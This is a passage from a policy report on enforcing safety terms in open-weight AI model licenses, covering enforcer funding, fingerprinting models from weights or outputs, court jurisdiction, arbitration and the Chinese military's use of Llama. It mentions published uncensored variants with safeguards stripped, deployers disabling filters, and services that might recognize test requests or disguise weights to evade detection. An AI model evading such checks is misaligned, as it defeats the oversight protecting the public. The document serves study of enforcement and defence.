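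Relying on donations limits how many cases an enforcer can bring. At $40,000 a case, a foundation would need $1 million a year to bring 25 cases. The Conservancy's record matching pledge of $211,939 would pay for about five. Donors can also influence an enforcer without giving orders. A foundation that relied on one wealthy supporter might avoid cases against companies in which that person had invested. It might also favor cases that appeal to donors over duller ones that would prevent more harm.

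Member fees would bring in steadier money. Deployers that follow the license could pay a yearly subscription, and in return the foundation would pursue rivals that don't. But the members would then be paying the body that is supposed to watch them. Large members would probably contribute the most, and the foundation would find it hard to sue a company that supplied a fifth of its budget. Members might also push it to concentrate on small outsiders, which are cheaper to sue and have no vote.

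One advantage of a levy on licensors is that they choose the terms and may already earn money from the model. If Moonshot really did collect 30% of what cloud companies earn from K3, even a small part of that could pay for a serious enforcement team. But licensors wouldn't want the foundation they fund to sue their best customers. If several foundations offered their services, licensors could choose the most lenient one. They could also avoid the levy altogether by releasing the next model under the MIT license.

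A licensor that pays the foundation an annual levy can threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome lawsuit. It would lose that threat if, when it released the model, it paid a lump sum into a fund reserved for enforcing that model's license. The foundation could then sue the licensor's largest customer without losing any of the money, though it might still worry about the payment for the licensor's next model. The fund would also have to last as long as people used the weights, and nobody can predict at release how long that will be.

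Any of these sources could pay for the case against the anonymous group, which penalties would never fund. A mixture is probably safer than one source, as long as no single payer gives so much that the foundation fears losing that money.

### Limits on what the enforcer can earn

The simplest safeguard is for the enforcer to give the penalties to someone else. Welte suggests giving them to free-software organizations, and a safety foundation could give them to a fund for victims of AI misuse. The penalties would still deter deployers, but the foundation would make no money from choosing easy cases.

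In discussing a tax on private enforcers, Landes and Posner point out that when an offender pays more than the enforcer receives, both can gain from a private deal. For example, a deployer that owes $100,000 to the victims' fund might offer the foundation $30,000 for "compliance training" if the foundation drops the claim. To prevent this, the foundation would have to publish every settlement and every payment it received from a deployer. The community enforcement principles favor confidential talks, but the foundation could keep the talks private and still publish the result.

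The foundation could instead recover only its costs, as Welte did from D-Link. In the earlier example, it would then expect to lose $4,000 on the start-up and $39,600 on the anonymous group. The start-up would still be the better case to pursue, but neither would make a profit, so the foundation would have no financial reason to look for missing notices. It would also need money from elsewhere to cover both losses.

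A cap on penalties has a more limited effect. If the license set a maximum of $45,000, the foundation's expected gain from the start-up would fall from $50,000 to $500, which would remove most of the temptation. The expected loss on the anonymous group would barely change. A cap would also make the clause easier to defend in court, but a large company might treat $45,000 as a low price for running without a filter. The cap could rise with the deployer's revenue, as long as the extra money didn't go to the foundation.

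Mandatory cure periods protect people who make honest mistakes, but the usual version wouldn't have stopped McHardy. GPL version 3 guarantees its 30-day grace period only for a first violation, and his income came from later ones. A safety license would have to extend the grace period to penalties under signed undertakings. It should also require the enforcer's first letter to list every breach the enforcer knows about, and bar penalties for any known breach left out. A deployer with a missing filter would owe a penalty only if it ignored the notice or had removed the filter on purpose.

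Published criteria for choosing cases could restore some of the judgment that Landes and Posner value in public agencies. The foundation might commit to ranking cases by how much harm enforcement could prevent and to ignoring trivial breaches. But it could easily disregard a commitment that exists only on its website when money runs short. The Mannheim settlement is a better model because a company can use the lack of a required vote as a defense in court. A safety license could likewise let a deployer defeat any penalty claim that falls outside the foundation's published criteria.

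Only Netfilter developers vote in the Netfilter vote, so neither the companies nor the users have a say. A foundation could avoid this by having a panel approve penalty claims. The panel could include a deployer, a security researcher and someone who speaks for victims, none of them paid from the penalties. It could block a bad case fairly easily but would have more trouble getting a good one started, because the case against the anonymous group still has a 99% chance of recovering nothing, and whoever funds the foundation would have to accept a long run of losses.

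## Can an enforcer find violations and identify the deployer?

However it is funded, a foundation can act only against breaches it knows about and deployers it can name. It has to rely on the traces left after people copy a model, change it and build it into products. Traces of the model itself last much better than traces of its license, but neither shows how the model is being used.

### What happens to the license

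Suppose a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face under the model safety term. If someone re-uploads it unchanged, the files are identical, so anyone can match the copy to the original. Fine-tuning changes the files, so the visible link to the original depends on whether the uploader names the base model. Hugging Face has a field for this but doesn't require or check it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) found that 29.6% of models named a base model. Some of the others had no base model because their developers trained them from scratch.

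Models are often published without the license text. The same audit scanned the files of 4,077 models labeled with one of three common permissive licenses and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. Even among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations, only seven included both the license text and a copyright notice.

Someone who sees the label "MIT" can look up the license text in seconds. A new safety license would lack a familiar name, so anyone who received a copy of the model without the license text would have little chance of learning the terms.

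Jewitt and colleagues then traced the few models with complete paperwork to applications on GitHub. The application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 such links (5.75%). A missing notice isn't always a breach, because the researchers searched for code that loads a model by name, and an application like that may download the model when it runs without including a copy. But people who see only the application learn nothing about the model's terms.

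In *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues, largely the same team, measured how often the type of license changes from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to an application that uses the model. They traced 232,270 of these chains, sorted the license labels into categories, including one for machine-learning licenses such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, and checked whether each category was still present at the next step. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared license.

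In chains with a known license at every step, only 4.2% of moves from a model with a machine-learning license led to an application that also had one. Most of the applications were labeled with a permissive license instead. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a machine-learning license, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a license, 314 declared a different type.

Permissive licenses survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. This figure probably overstates how carefully people preserve them, because many developers choose a permissive license for their own code anyway, so the labels can match by coincidence.

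An application's label may also describe only the application's own code. StarCoder's restrictions could still apply to someone running one of those 314 applications, but that person may never have seen them. A missing label therefore makes a contract claim much harder to prove.

The study compared labels rather than full license texts and covered mostly popular models. It also had to exclude models that didn't declare their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare it. The earlier *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that 35.5% of moves from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. That lower figure seems to be a share of all such moves, including those from models that had no restrictive terms.

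### Variants without safeguards

Many people openly publish models whose safeguards they have removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original variants of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked them by hand. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, mention hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

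These variants are easy to find because their publishers advertise them. 10a Labs searched largely by keyword, and a foundation could do the same, but someone who wanted to avoid attention would leave the keywords out.

Publishing such a variant often doesn't violate any safety term. About 30% of the models and copies in the survey came from Alibaba's Qwen family, most of which has a permissive license. Under the model safety term, the foundation could act if the publisher didn't post a refusal-test score.

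There is little evidence on how often hosts remove these models. One account that published 936 of the compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site or the owner removed it. Taking down an original has a limited effect because other accounts and sites keep their copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a foundation could reduce the supply of new ones by concentrating on a few publishers.

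### Recognizing a model

A model's weights can reveal its origin even after its name and license are removed, because fine-tuning leaves the weights close to those of the parent model, while separately trained models have unrelated weights. A fingerprint is a measurement of this similarity.

One simple measure takes the same positions in two models and treats the weights there as two long lists, a and b:

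similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

The result is close to 1 if the lists are nearly proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that combines this measure with three others. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes.

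The tool can also estimate how much of each model went into a merge. If a merge is 70% model A and 30% model B, a weight of 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B becomes about 0.13. The tool can estimate the proportions from about half a million sampled weights. For one merge, the creator had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. A foundation could use this to show that a merge contained its licensor's model, but it has to give the tool a list of possible parent models.

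Comparing weights can't detect copying by a model trained to imitate another model's answers, because the two share no weights. Deliberate disguise can defeat some of the measures, and extensive ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a match. In tests on modified versions of Llama 2, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning clearly lowered scores on two older weight-based measures, though the paper's own method still gave a nearly perfect match.

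When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders can see only the model's answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether a suspect model has inherited mistakes from the original. They pick 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then check whether the suspect picks the same wrong answers. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another test, TOPF, which compares how likely the original and several unrelated models would each have been to write the suspect's answers.

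| Test | What the enforcer needs | Related models detected | Unrelated models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Three older tests, in the TOPF study | Weights | 49–92%, depending on the test and model | 3% |
| TOPF | Answers | 54–100%, depending on the model | 3% |
| Stemma | Answers | 87.8% | 1% |
| LLMPrint, in its developers' study | Answers | Over 81.2% | Under 1.5% |
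| LLMPrint, in the Stemma study | Answers | 7.1% | 1% |

The two LLMPrint results show how much detection depends on test conditions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which introduced the method, reported the much better figure. In the Stemma study, many suspect models received questions in a different format from the original model, and all the older methods did badly. When the formats matched, the best older method detected 81.6% of related models. An enforcer testing a real service often won't know how the company formats its requests.

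A 1% false-positive rate is high for a foundation that tests services indiscriminately. Suppose it tests 10,000 services and 100 of them run its licensor's model. With Stemma's error rates, it would flag about 88 of those 100 but also 99 of the 9,900 unrelated services, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. If it tested only 200 services it already had reason to suspect, and half of them ran the model, it would flag the same 88 and about one unrelated service. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for enforcement. They also didn't test the method against a company that was trying to evade it.

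A dispute in South Korea shows how a weak comparison can mislead. On January 1, 2026, the head of another AI company claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity in one small group of weights. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive responded the next day by showing training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 industry and government officials. The dispute was over within days. The accuser's analysis, *solar vs glm*, concedes that the measure can't establish whether one model derives from another.

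Upstage opened its records voluntarily, but a similar dispute in 2025 ended less clearly. Anonymous accusers claimed that Huawei had built a model from one of Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that Huawei denied it, the accusers' analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

Developers could make identification easier by building a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into a model before releasing it. A licensor could also give each registered downloader a slightly different copy and trace a leak to its source. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of any method for tracing a model's origin in the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families released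 in 2025.

### Downloads, services and private use

An enforcer has the most evidence when the model is available for public download. The foundation can compare the weights with the original, run the refusal test and prove a breach of clauses 2 and 5 of the model safety term without anyone's cooperation. But it may know the uploader only by a username.

With a public service, the foundation usually knows the company's name and can test the service as a customer. Checking the filter is harder, because a single response doesn't show whether it is on. The model may refuse a request without the filter, and the filter can miss a dangerous answer. The foundation would have to send the same set of requests to the service and to its own filtered copy. If its copy blocked 95 out of 100 and the service answered 60, that would suggest the company wasn't running the filter properly. But the company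 might run the filter only for certain customers, or recognize the test requests and treat them differently.

When a deployer uses the model privately on its own machines, outsiders cannot see that use. The foundation has no file to download and no service to query. After a cyberattack, investigators can rarely tell from the malicious code which model, if any, helped write it.

Even proof that an attacker had the model wouldn't prove a breach of clause 4. The attacker might have used a different model or none at all, so the foundation would need records of what the attacker asked the model to do. McDuff and colleagues similarly write that software that scans code for licensed components can find that a program uses a particular model, but may not detect whether the use is forbidden.

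### What a court can order

In the United States, private parties can compel very little before they sue. But under section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner or its agent can get a subpoena ordering a host to identify an alleged infringer. A court clerk issues it without a judge's approval. The applicant must swear that it wants the name only to protect a copyright, so a foundation with only a contract claim can't use this route. The host may also have nothing more than an email address, and the user can object. In 2022 a federal judge in California threw out such a subpoena to Twitter, partly to protect an anonymous poster's freedom of speech.

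Federal courts let people record testimony before a lawsuit if the testimony might otherwise be lost, but generally not to find out whether they have a case. Some states allow more. Texas permits questioning under oath to investigate a possible claim, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a company couldn't use this procedure to unmask an anonymous blogger without showing that Texas courts had jurisdiction over the blogger.

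English courts can order someone innocently caught up in wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer. In the leading case, *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), the House of Lords made the customs authorities name the importers of a chemical that infringed a company's patent. A foundation could seek a similar order against a model host or a cloud company. Like French judges, English judges can also authorize a surprise search for evidence, but only if the applicant has a very strong case.

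A lawsuit gives an American plaintiff much greater powers to investigate. During discovery, the foundation could demand filter settings and usage logs, question engineers under oath and have an expert inspect the servers. In late 2025, for example, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of its users' ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in copyright cases brought by news publishers and authors.

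But to get that far, the foundation needs enough facts to make its claim plausible, because a judge will dismiss a complaint based only on suspicion. The foundation can gather those facts if a public service answers requests the filter should block. If the model is used privately, the foundation would often need evidence from the logs, which it could see only if the lawsuit went ahead.

The logs may not exist either, because American law doesn't generally require a deployer to record how it uses a model. The deployer must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If the deployer rents its computers, the foundation can subpoena the cloud company for the customer's name and billing records. Federal privacy law usually prevents the cloud company from handing over the contents of stored communications in a civil case, so the foundation would have to get those from the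 deployer.

### Audit clauses and insiders

A license can create some of these powers in advance. Commercial software companies have long reserved the right to check how many copies a customer has installed. A safety license could include a similar clause:

> A deployer that offers the model to others must keep records of its filter settings for two years. Once a year, or whenever the foundation has evidence of a breach, an independent auditor may inspect those records and the running system. The auditor may tell the foundation only whether the deployer complied.

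This would help because refusing an audit is itself a breach, and an easy one to prove. The foundation would only have to show that the deployer had turned the auditor away, not that the filter was off. The last sentence protects trade secrets and customers' conversations, which would otherwise give companies a good reason to refuse.

The foundation can audit only deployers it knows about. The licensor could require people to register before downloading, but anyone who got a re-uploaded copy would be missing from the list. Audits also cost money and disrupt work, which gives deployers another reason to choose a model with a permissive license.

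An employee may know that a company has turned off its filter even when no outsider could find out. Private enforcers have paid for this kind of information before. BSA, a trade group for software companies, has offered rewards of up to $1 million for reports of businesses using unlicensed software. A safety foundation could offer similar rewards, but it would have to check each report carefully, because rewards also attract people with grudges or weak evidence.

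Informants would take a serious risk. A federal law from 2016 protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Breaking a private license may not count, and a report to the foundation's staff wouldn't qualify unless it went through a lawyer. The license could make deployers promise not to punish employees who report breaches, and let those employees enforce the promise. That might reassure an engineer at an established company. A member of a criminal group would need protection from the other members and probably immunity from prosecution, which a private foundation can't offer.

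## Can an enforcer reach deployers in other countries?

Many of the deployers a foundation identifies will be abroad. Whether it can enforce a license against them is really four questions:

1. Jurisdiction: which country's courts may hear the case?
2. Applicable law: which country's rules will the court use? Judges often apply foreign law, particularly to contracts.
3. Territorial reach: do those rules cover what the deployer did abroad?
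4. Collection: will a court where the deployer keeps its money and computers make it pay or obey?

A court in California might have power over a Polish company and apply American copyright law, but find that this law doesn't cover anything the company did in Poland.

### Copyright and borders

Nearly every country has promised by treaty to protect foreign authors as it protects its own, but each country's copyright law covers only what happens on its own territory. In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that American copyright law didn't apply to the sale of videos of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine* abroad, even if someone in the United States had authorized it. Getty's British claim over the training of Stable Diffusion faced the same territorial limit.

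A license can't change which country's copyright law applies by including a choice-of-law clause. EU courts decide an infringement claim under the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, and the parties can't agree on a different law. A clause choosing California law may settle what the license means, but it doesn't make American copyright law apply in Jakarta.

Countries may well disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. Suppose Chinese courts decided it does and American courts decided it doesn't. Moonshot could then stop an unlicensed deployer from running Kimi on a server in Shanghai, but the deployer could move the model to a server in Virginia and keep most of its customers.

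Free-software enforcers rarely had this problem, because a router or a television carries its copy of the software into every country where it is sold. An online AI service sends its customers only answers. In *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a Polish broadcaster infringed American copyrights by streaming programs from Poland, because the programs appeared on screens in the United States. A chatbot's answers don't display its weights, so a company in Poland could serve millions of Americans from an unfiltered model without infringing any American copyright that might exist in the weights.

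The company would be more exposed if it had ever used American computers. Some US courts let a copyright owner claim profits made abroad from a copy first made unlawfully in the United States. If the company had stripped out the filter on a rented server in Oregon and then moved the model to Warsaw, it might owe the owner some of what it earned there.

### Which court can hear the case?

An American court can hear almost any claim against a company headquartered in the court's state. To sue a foreign company there, the foundation generally has to show that the company deliberately dealt with that state and that the claim is connected to those dealings. The foundation's address doesn't count, and a website that Americans can open isn't enough.

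The Ninth Circuit has been fairly willing to let people sue foreign websites. In *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), it let a Japanese film producer sue the operators of a video site run from Hong Kong, although only about 5% of the site's visitors were American. The operators had hosted the site in Utah and paid for a service that made it load faster in North America. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the court let a Californian sue a Canadian company that had put tracking software on his phone, even though the company treated Californians like everyone else. The foundation could probably sue in California over a model service sold to Californians, but it usually could not reach a deployer that downloads the weights and serves only customers in its own country.

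An enforcer can reach some foreign deployers more easily with a copyright claim than with a contract claim. If no single state's courts could hear a case, a federal procedural rule lets a court consider a foreign company's dealings with the whole United States when deciding whether it has jurisdiction. The rule covers only claims under federal law, and contract claims arise under state law. An enforcer might therefore be able to sue a deployer with a few customers in each of fifty states for infringement but not for breach of contract.

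In the EU, a claimant can normally sue people and companies in the member state where they are based. It can also bring a contract claim where the defendant should have performed, or an infringement claim where the harm occurred. Suing where the harm occurred can limit the damages available. In *Pinckney v. KDG Mediatech* (2013), a songwriter in Toulouse sued an Austrian company that had pressed his songs onto CDs, which British firms then sold online. The CJEU held that French courts could hear the case because people in France could buy the CDs, but that they could award damages only for the harm in France. A foundation that wanted one order covering a deployer's whole business would do better to sue where the deployer is based.

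### Choosing a court in the license

A license can set in advance which law applies and which courts hear disputes with people who accept it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) applies California law and gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, even for European deployers, whose contract is with Meta's Irish subsidiary. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* sends disputes over older Gemma models to courts in Santa Clara County. A Qwen license from 2024, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, specified Chinese law and the courts of Hangzhou, where Alibaba is headquartered.

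The licenses for several newer models don't specify a governing law or a court. These include Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3, the MIT license, which DeepSeek uses for V4-Pro, and Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3.8-27B and, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the newest Gemma models. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the custom license for Qwen3.8-Max as similar to the MIT license with commercial terms added.

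If a license doesn't say which country's law governs it, the court decides using its ordinary rules. An EU court would usually apply the law of the country where the party providing the main service under the contract is based. With a free license that is probably the licensor, so a German judge might have to interpret Kimi K3's license under Chinese law. American courts weigh several connections, such as where the parties are and where they were supposed to carry out the contract, so the result is harder to predict.

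Choosing the licensor's home court can also be of limited use. *Enforcing U.S. Judgments in China*, a guide by Harris Sliwoski, a law firm that handles such cases, advises against choosing American courts if the other side's assets are in China. Chinese companies know that the winner would still have to take the judgment to a Chinese court, so the clause doesn't worry them much. An American foundation suing a deployer in Shenzhen might be better off with the old Qwen clause than with Meta's.

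Some licenses exclude whole countries. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Huxiu reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax excluded the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea from the license for its video model H3. MiniMax attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios and the others to changing regulation. If copyright covers the weights, a deployer in an excluded country infringes just by copying them. But suing that deployer for breach of the license would be harder, because the developer refused to offer it one.

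### Collecting a court judgment

A judgment has direct force only in the country whose court issued it. If the deployer's bank accounts and servers are elsewhere, the foundation has to ask a court there to recognize the judgment, and no worldwide treaty requires that court to agree. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention had 33 contracting parties in May 2025, according to HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China is not a party, according to Harris Sliwoski. The law firm Stephens Scown points out that the convention also excludes intellectual property, so it would help mainly with contract claims.

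China and the United States rely on reciprocity, so each country's courts are more willing to recognize the other's judgments if they expect the same treatment. An American court enforced a Chinese judgment against a helicopter maker in 2009, and a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* reports that Chinese courts recognized 32 foreign judgments between 2016 and 2025, compared with two in the previous decade.

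China's Supreme People's Court reports a much larger figure, 972 foreign judgments in 2025 alone, according to the law firm JTN (2026). Much of the difference may come from divorces. The smaller count comes from a China Justice Observer series whose *December 2025 Update* (2025) leaves them out. That count is probably a better guide for a foundation suing a company.

In New York, a trial judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment because of doubts about China's courts in general. An appeals court reversed the decision, holding that such criticism can't replace evidence about the particular case. Chinese courts also review foreign judgments case by case. They can refuse to enforce one if the defendant didn't receive proper notice, if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, or if enforcement would violate China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Notice is often a problem because China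 objects to foreign plaintiffs sending court papers by mail.

For a safety foundation, cost may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Harris Sliwoski says that preparing the American documents alone often costs more than $50,000 and that trying to enforce a judgment rarely makes sense for less than $1 million. Statutory damages are capped at $150,000, and a Chinese court might not enforce even that amount in full. Courts in Guangzhou have refused to enforce the punitive part of American awards, and a large award to a plaintiff that lost nothing could look punitive.

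The foundation would usually prefer an order to turn the filter back on, but such orders are even harder to enforce abroad. English judges traditionally enforce foreign judgments only if they are for a fixed sum of money, unless a treaty or statute provides otherwise. The uniform statutes that most American states have adopted also cover only money judgments.

### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private tribunal decide their dispute. The tribunal's decision, called an award, is generally easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment, because the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in member countries to enforce foreign awards. The convention has 172 parties, including China, Germany and the United States, according to the *Contracting States* list on its website. A court can refuse to enforce an award for a few reasons, such as an invalid arbitration agreement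 or a conflict with public policy, but not just because it thinks the tribunal misread the license. An award can also order someone to do something, though local courts differ in how readily they enforce such orders.

At least one AI developer has tried this. A license from MiniMax sends disputes to the Singapore International Arbitration Centre and applies Singapore law. A safety license could do the same:

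> A tribunal of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, sitting in Singapore, will decide any dispute about this term. The foundation may bring a claim in its own name and may also ask any court with jurisdiction for an urgent order.

Downloading a model doesn't necessarily create such an agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit considered a free program whose license included an arbitration clause. Users could click the download button without seeing the license, which was mentioned only farther down the page. The court held that they hadn't agreed to arbitrate. Requiring users to click to accept the license would probably solve this in the United States.

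Another difficulty is that the New York Convention requires a written agreement, which it describes as a signed document or an exchange of letters or telegrams. In 2006 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, recommended that courts treat these as examples rather than a complete list. Some national laws are stricter. German law generally requires a consumer to sign an arbitration agreement in a separate document, so clicking to accept a license might bind a software company in Munich but not a hobbyist. Countries can also limit the Convention to commercial relationships, as China and the United States have done, and a hobbyist could argue that downloading a free model doesn't create one.

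An arbitration clause also limits the foundation's other options. China Justice Observer describes a case in which an American company sued in the United States despite an arbitration agreement and won a default judgment. A Chinese court refused to enforce the judgment, holding that the defendant hadn't given up its right to arbitrate by failing to appear in the American court.

The foundation cannot use arbitration against people who got a re-uploaded copy and never agreed to arbitrate. It would have to sue them for infringement, and the territorial limits of copyright would apply again.

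### One case in four countries

Suppose a developer in Beijing publishes a model under the model safety term and names a foundation in California as the enforcer. A fine-tuner in Berlin accepts the term, removes the filter and uploads the result without the license. A company in Jakarta downloads this version and uses it to serve customers across Southeast Asia.

The foundation would do best to sue the fine-tuner in Germany. The model safety term doesn't specify a court, and a judge in California might find that the fine-tuner had too few ties to the state to be sued there. A German court clearly has jurisdiction over someone in Berlin, and the foundation wouldn't need another country to enforce the judgment. The foundation might have to deposit money to cover the fine-tuner's legal costs, since German law often requires this of claimants from outside Europe.

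The court would probably decide the contract claim under Chinese law, with help from an expert. China's Civil Code allows a third party to enforce a promise if the contract gives that party the right to demand performance. The wording suggested earlier, in which deployers make their promises directly to the foundation, would help. The court could then order the fine-tuner to take down the upload and impose fines if it disobeyed.

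An infringement claim would depend on whether German copyright covers the weights. If it does, the foundation might be able to sue without owning the copyright, which it couldn't do in the Ninth Circuit. German courts sometimes let a rights owner authorize another party to sue if that party has its own legitimate interest in the case.

The company in Jakarta keeps its copy in any event. It never accepted the term, so the foundation has no contract claim against it. American and German copyright don't cover what it does on its own servers in Indonesia, so the foundation would have to rely on Indonesian copyright. It would need to persuade an Indonesian court that the law protects numbers produced by training and that the foundation has the right to sue. Unless it proves both, the claim fails before collecting money becomes an issue. An American judgment wouldn't change this, because Indonesian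 courts don't enforce foreign judgments and would make the foundation start again.

If the company had downloaded the original model and accepted a version of the term with the arbitration clause, the foundation could win an award in Singapore and ask the Indonesian courts to enforce it, because Indonesia is a party to the New York Convention. The company's location would still make the case slow and expensive, but the foundation would have a claim. The foundation has no such claim now because the fine-tuner uploaded the model without its license.

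### Deployers beyond the courts' reach

A license remains hard to enforce against anonymous deployers even if a court is willing to help. American judges sometimes allow a lawsuit against an unnamed person and let the plaintiff deliver the papers by email. A host might then remove a file in response to a judgment, but the foundation can't collect money from someone it can't find, or enforce an order against them.

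The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act prevents American courts from hearing most lawsuits against foreign governments. It makes exceptions for commercial activity connected to the United States and for governments that have waived their immunity or agreed to arbitrate. A foundation might argue that accepting a software license is commercial, because courts look at the type of act rather than its purpose. Even if the foundation won, the Act would generally prevent it from seizing military property to pay the judgment.

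The US government is also hard to control through copyright. A copyright owner can sue it for money in a special court but can't get an injunction, so a federal agency could pay compensation and leave the filter off. US states are even better protected against damages. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected a videographer's copyright claim against North Carolina, which had posted his footage of a shipwreck.

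Some states obstruct foreign claims. Since 2020, Russian law has let companies under foreign sanctions bring their disputes to Russian courts even if they had agreed to litigate or arbitrate abroad. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations to give foreign courts data stored in China unless Chinese authorities approve, which could keep a deployer's usage logs out of an American case. North Korea hasn't joined the New York Convention.

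### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known apparent breach of a model license involved several of these obstacles. On November 1, 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's early Llama models. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aerospace company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

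It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. The researchers didn't report whether anyone had put it into service, and a vice president of AI research at Meta called its training data "a drop in the ocean". The applicable license is also uncertain, because Pomfret and Pang identify the base model as Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, which fits the first, restricted LLaMA.

The Chinese army researchers who used Meta's models were easy to identify because they had published papers under their own names. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its use policy, which banned military uses. There is no sign that Meta sued. A lawsuit in California would have had to overcome sovereign immunity. To enforce a judgment against the researchers, Meta would then have needed a Chinese court to find the judgment consistent with China's security.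 RSIS (2025), a policy school in Singapore, later used the case to argue that countries should pay more attention to military uses of open models.

Meta responded by changing who could use Llama for military work. Within days, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that the company was making Llama available to American agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta soon extended this to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions, and that it would consult the US government about including more countries. A foundation enforcing Llama's license would have had to treat a military use as a breach by one army even though another army was permitted the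 same use.

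## Where do private rules bind companies, and could they bind AI deployers?

Suing a deployer in Jakarta may be hopeless, but some private bodies discipline companies around the world and rarely need a court. Visa can make a shop pay when hackers steal its customers' card numbers. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, can put a domain seller out of business. Each controls something its members use every day, so members usually have to contest a penalty after they have lost money or access.

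### Card networks

A shop that accepts Visa cards usually has a contract with the bank or processor that handles its card payments, not with Visa. The bank or processor has its own contract with Visa, which requires it to make its shops follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for protecting card data that grew out of the big card networks' own security programs. It passes this duty on to the shop and makes the shop promise to repay anything Visa charges it. Large merchants must also submit a yearly security assessment, so the networks learn something about them before a break-in.

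From December 2009 to December 2010, hackers in the network of Genesco, an American shoe retailer, captured card numbers on their way to its two banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third (BakerHostetler, *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*). Visa charged the banks $13.3 million and fined each another $5,000, according to Dissent (2013), in *Genesco takes VISA to court over data breach*. The banks paid and took the money from Genesco's accounts. They then assigned Genesco their claims against Visa, so Genesco had to recover the money itself.

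Genesco sued in March 2013, arguing that Visa had ignored its own conditions for charging a bank. According to Digital Transactions, those conditions were that at least 10,000 accounts had been compromised, that a security violation had led to the theft, and that fraud on the accounts exceeded the normal level. The court let Genesco's claims under California law go ahead, as ZwillGen's *Allegations that PCI Fines Violate Public Policy Survive Summary Judgement* reports. But it wouldn't rule in Genesco's favor before the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Genesco Wins One, Loses One in Its Case Challenging PCI DSS Fines* (2013). The case settled, and in its 2017 financial year Genesco booked a gain of $8.9 million from settling litigation over the break-in. It seems to have recovered much of the money, but years later.

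A safety foundation would want the power to collect money before a dispute is resolved. Genesco's experience also shows the danger of that power, because Visa decided whether its own conditions were met and then kept the money while Genesco disputed the decision.

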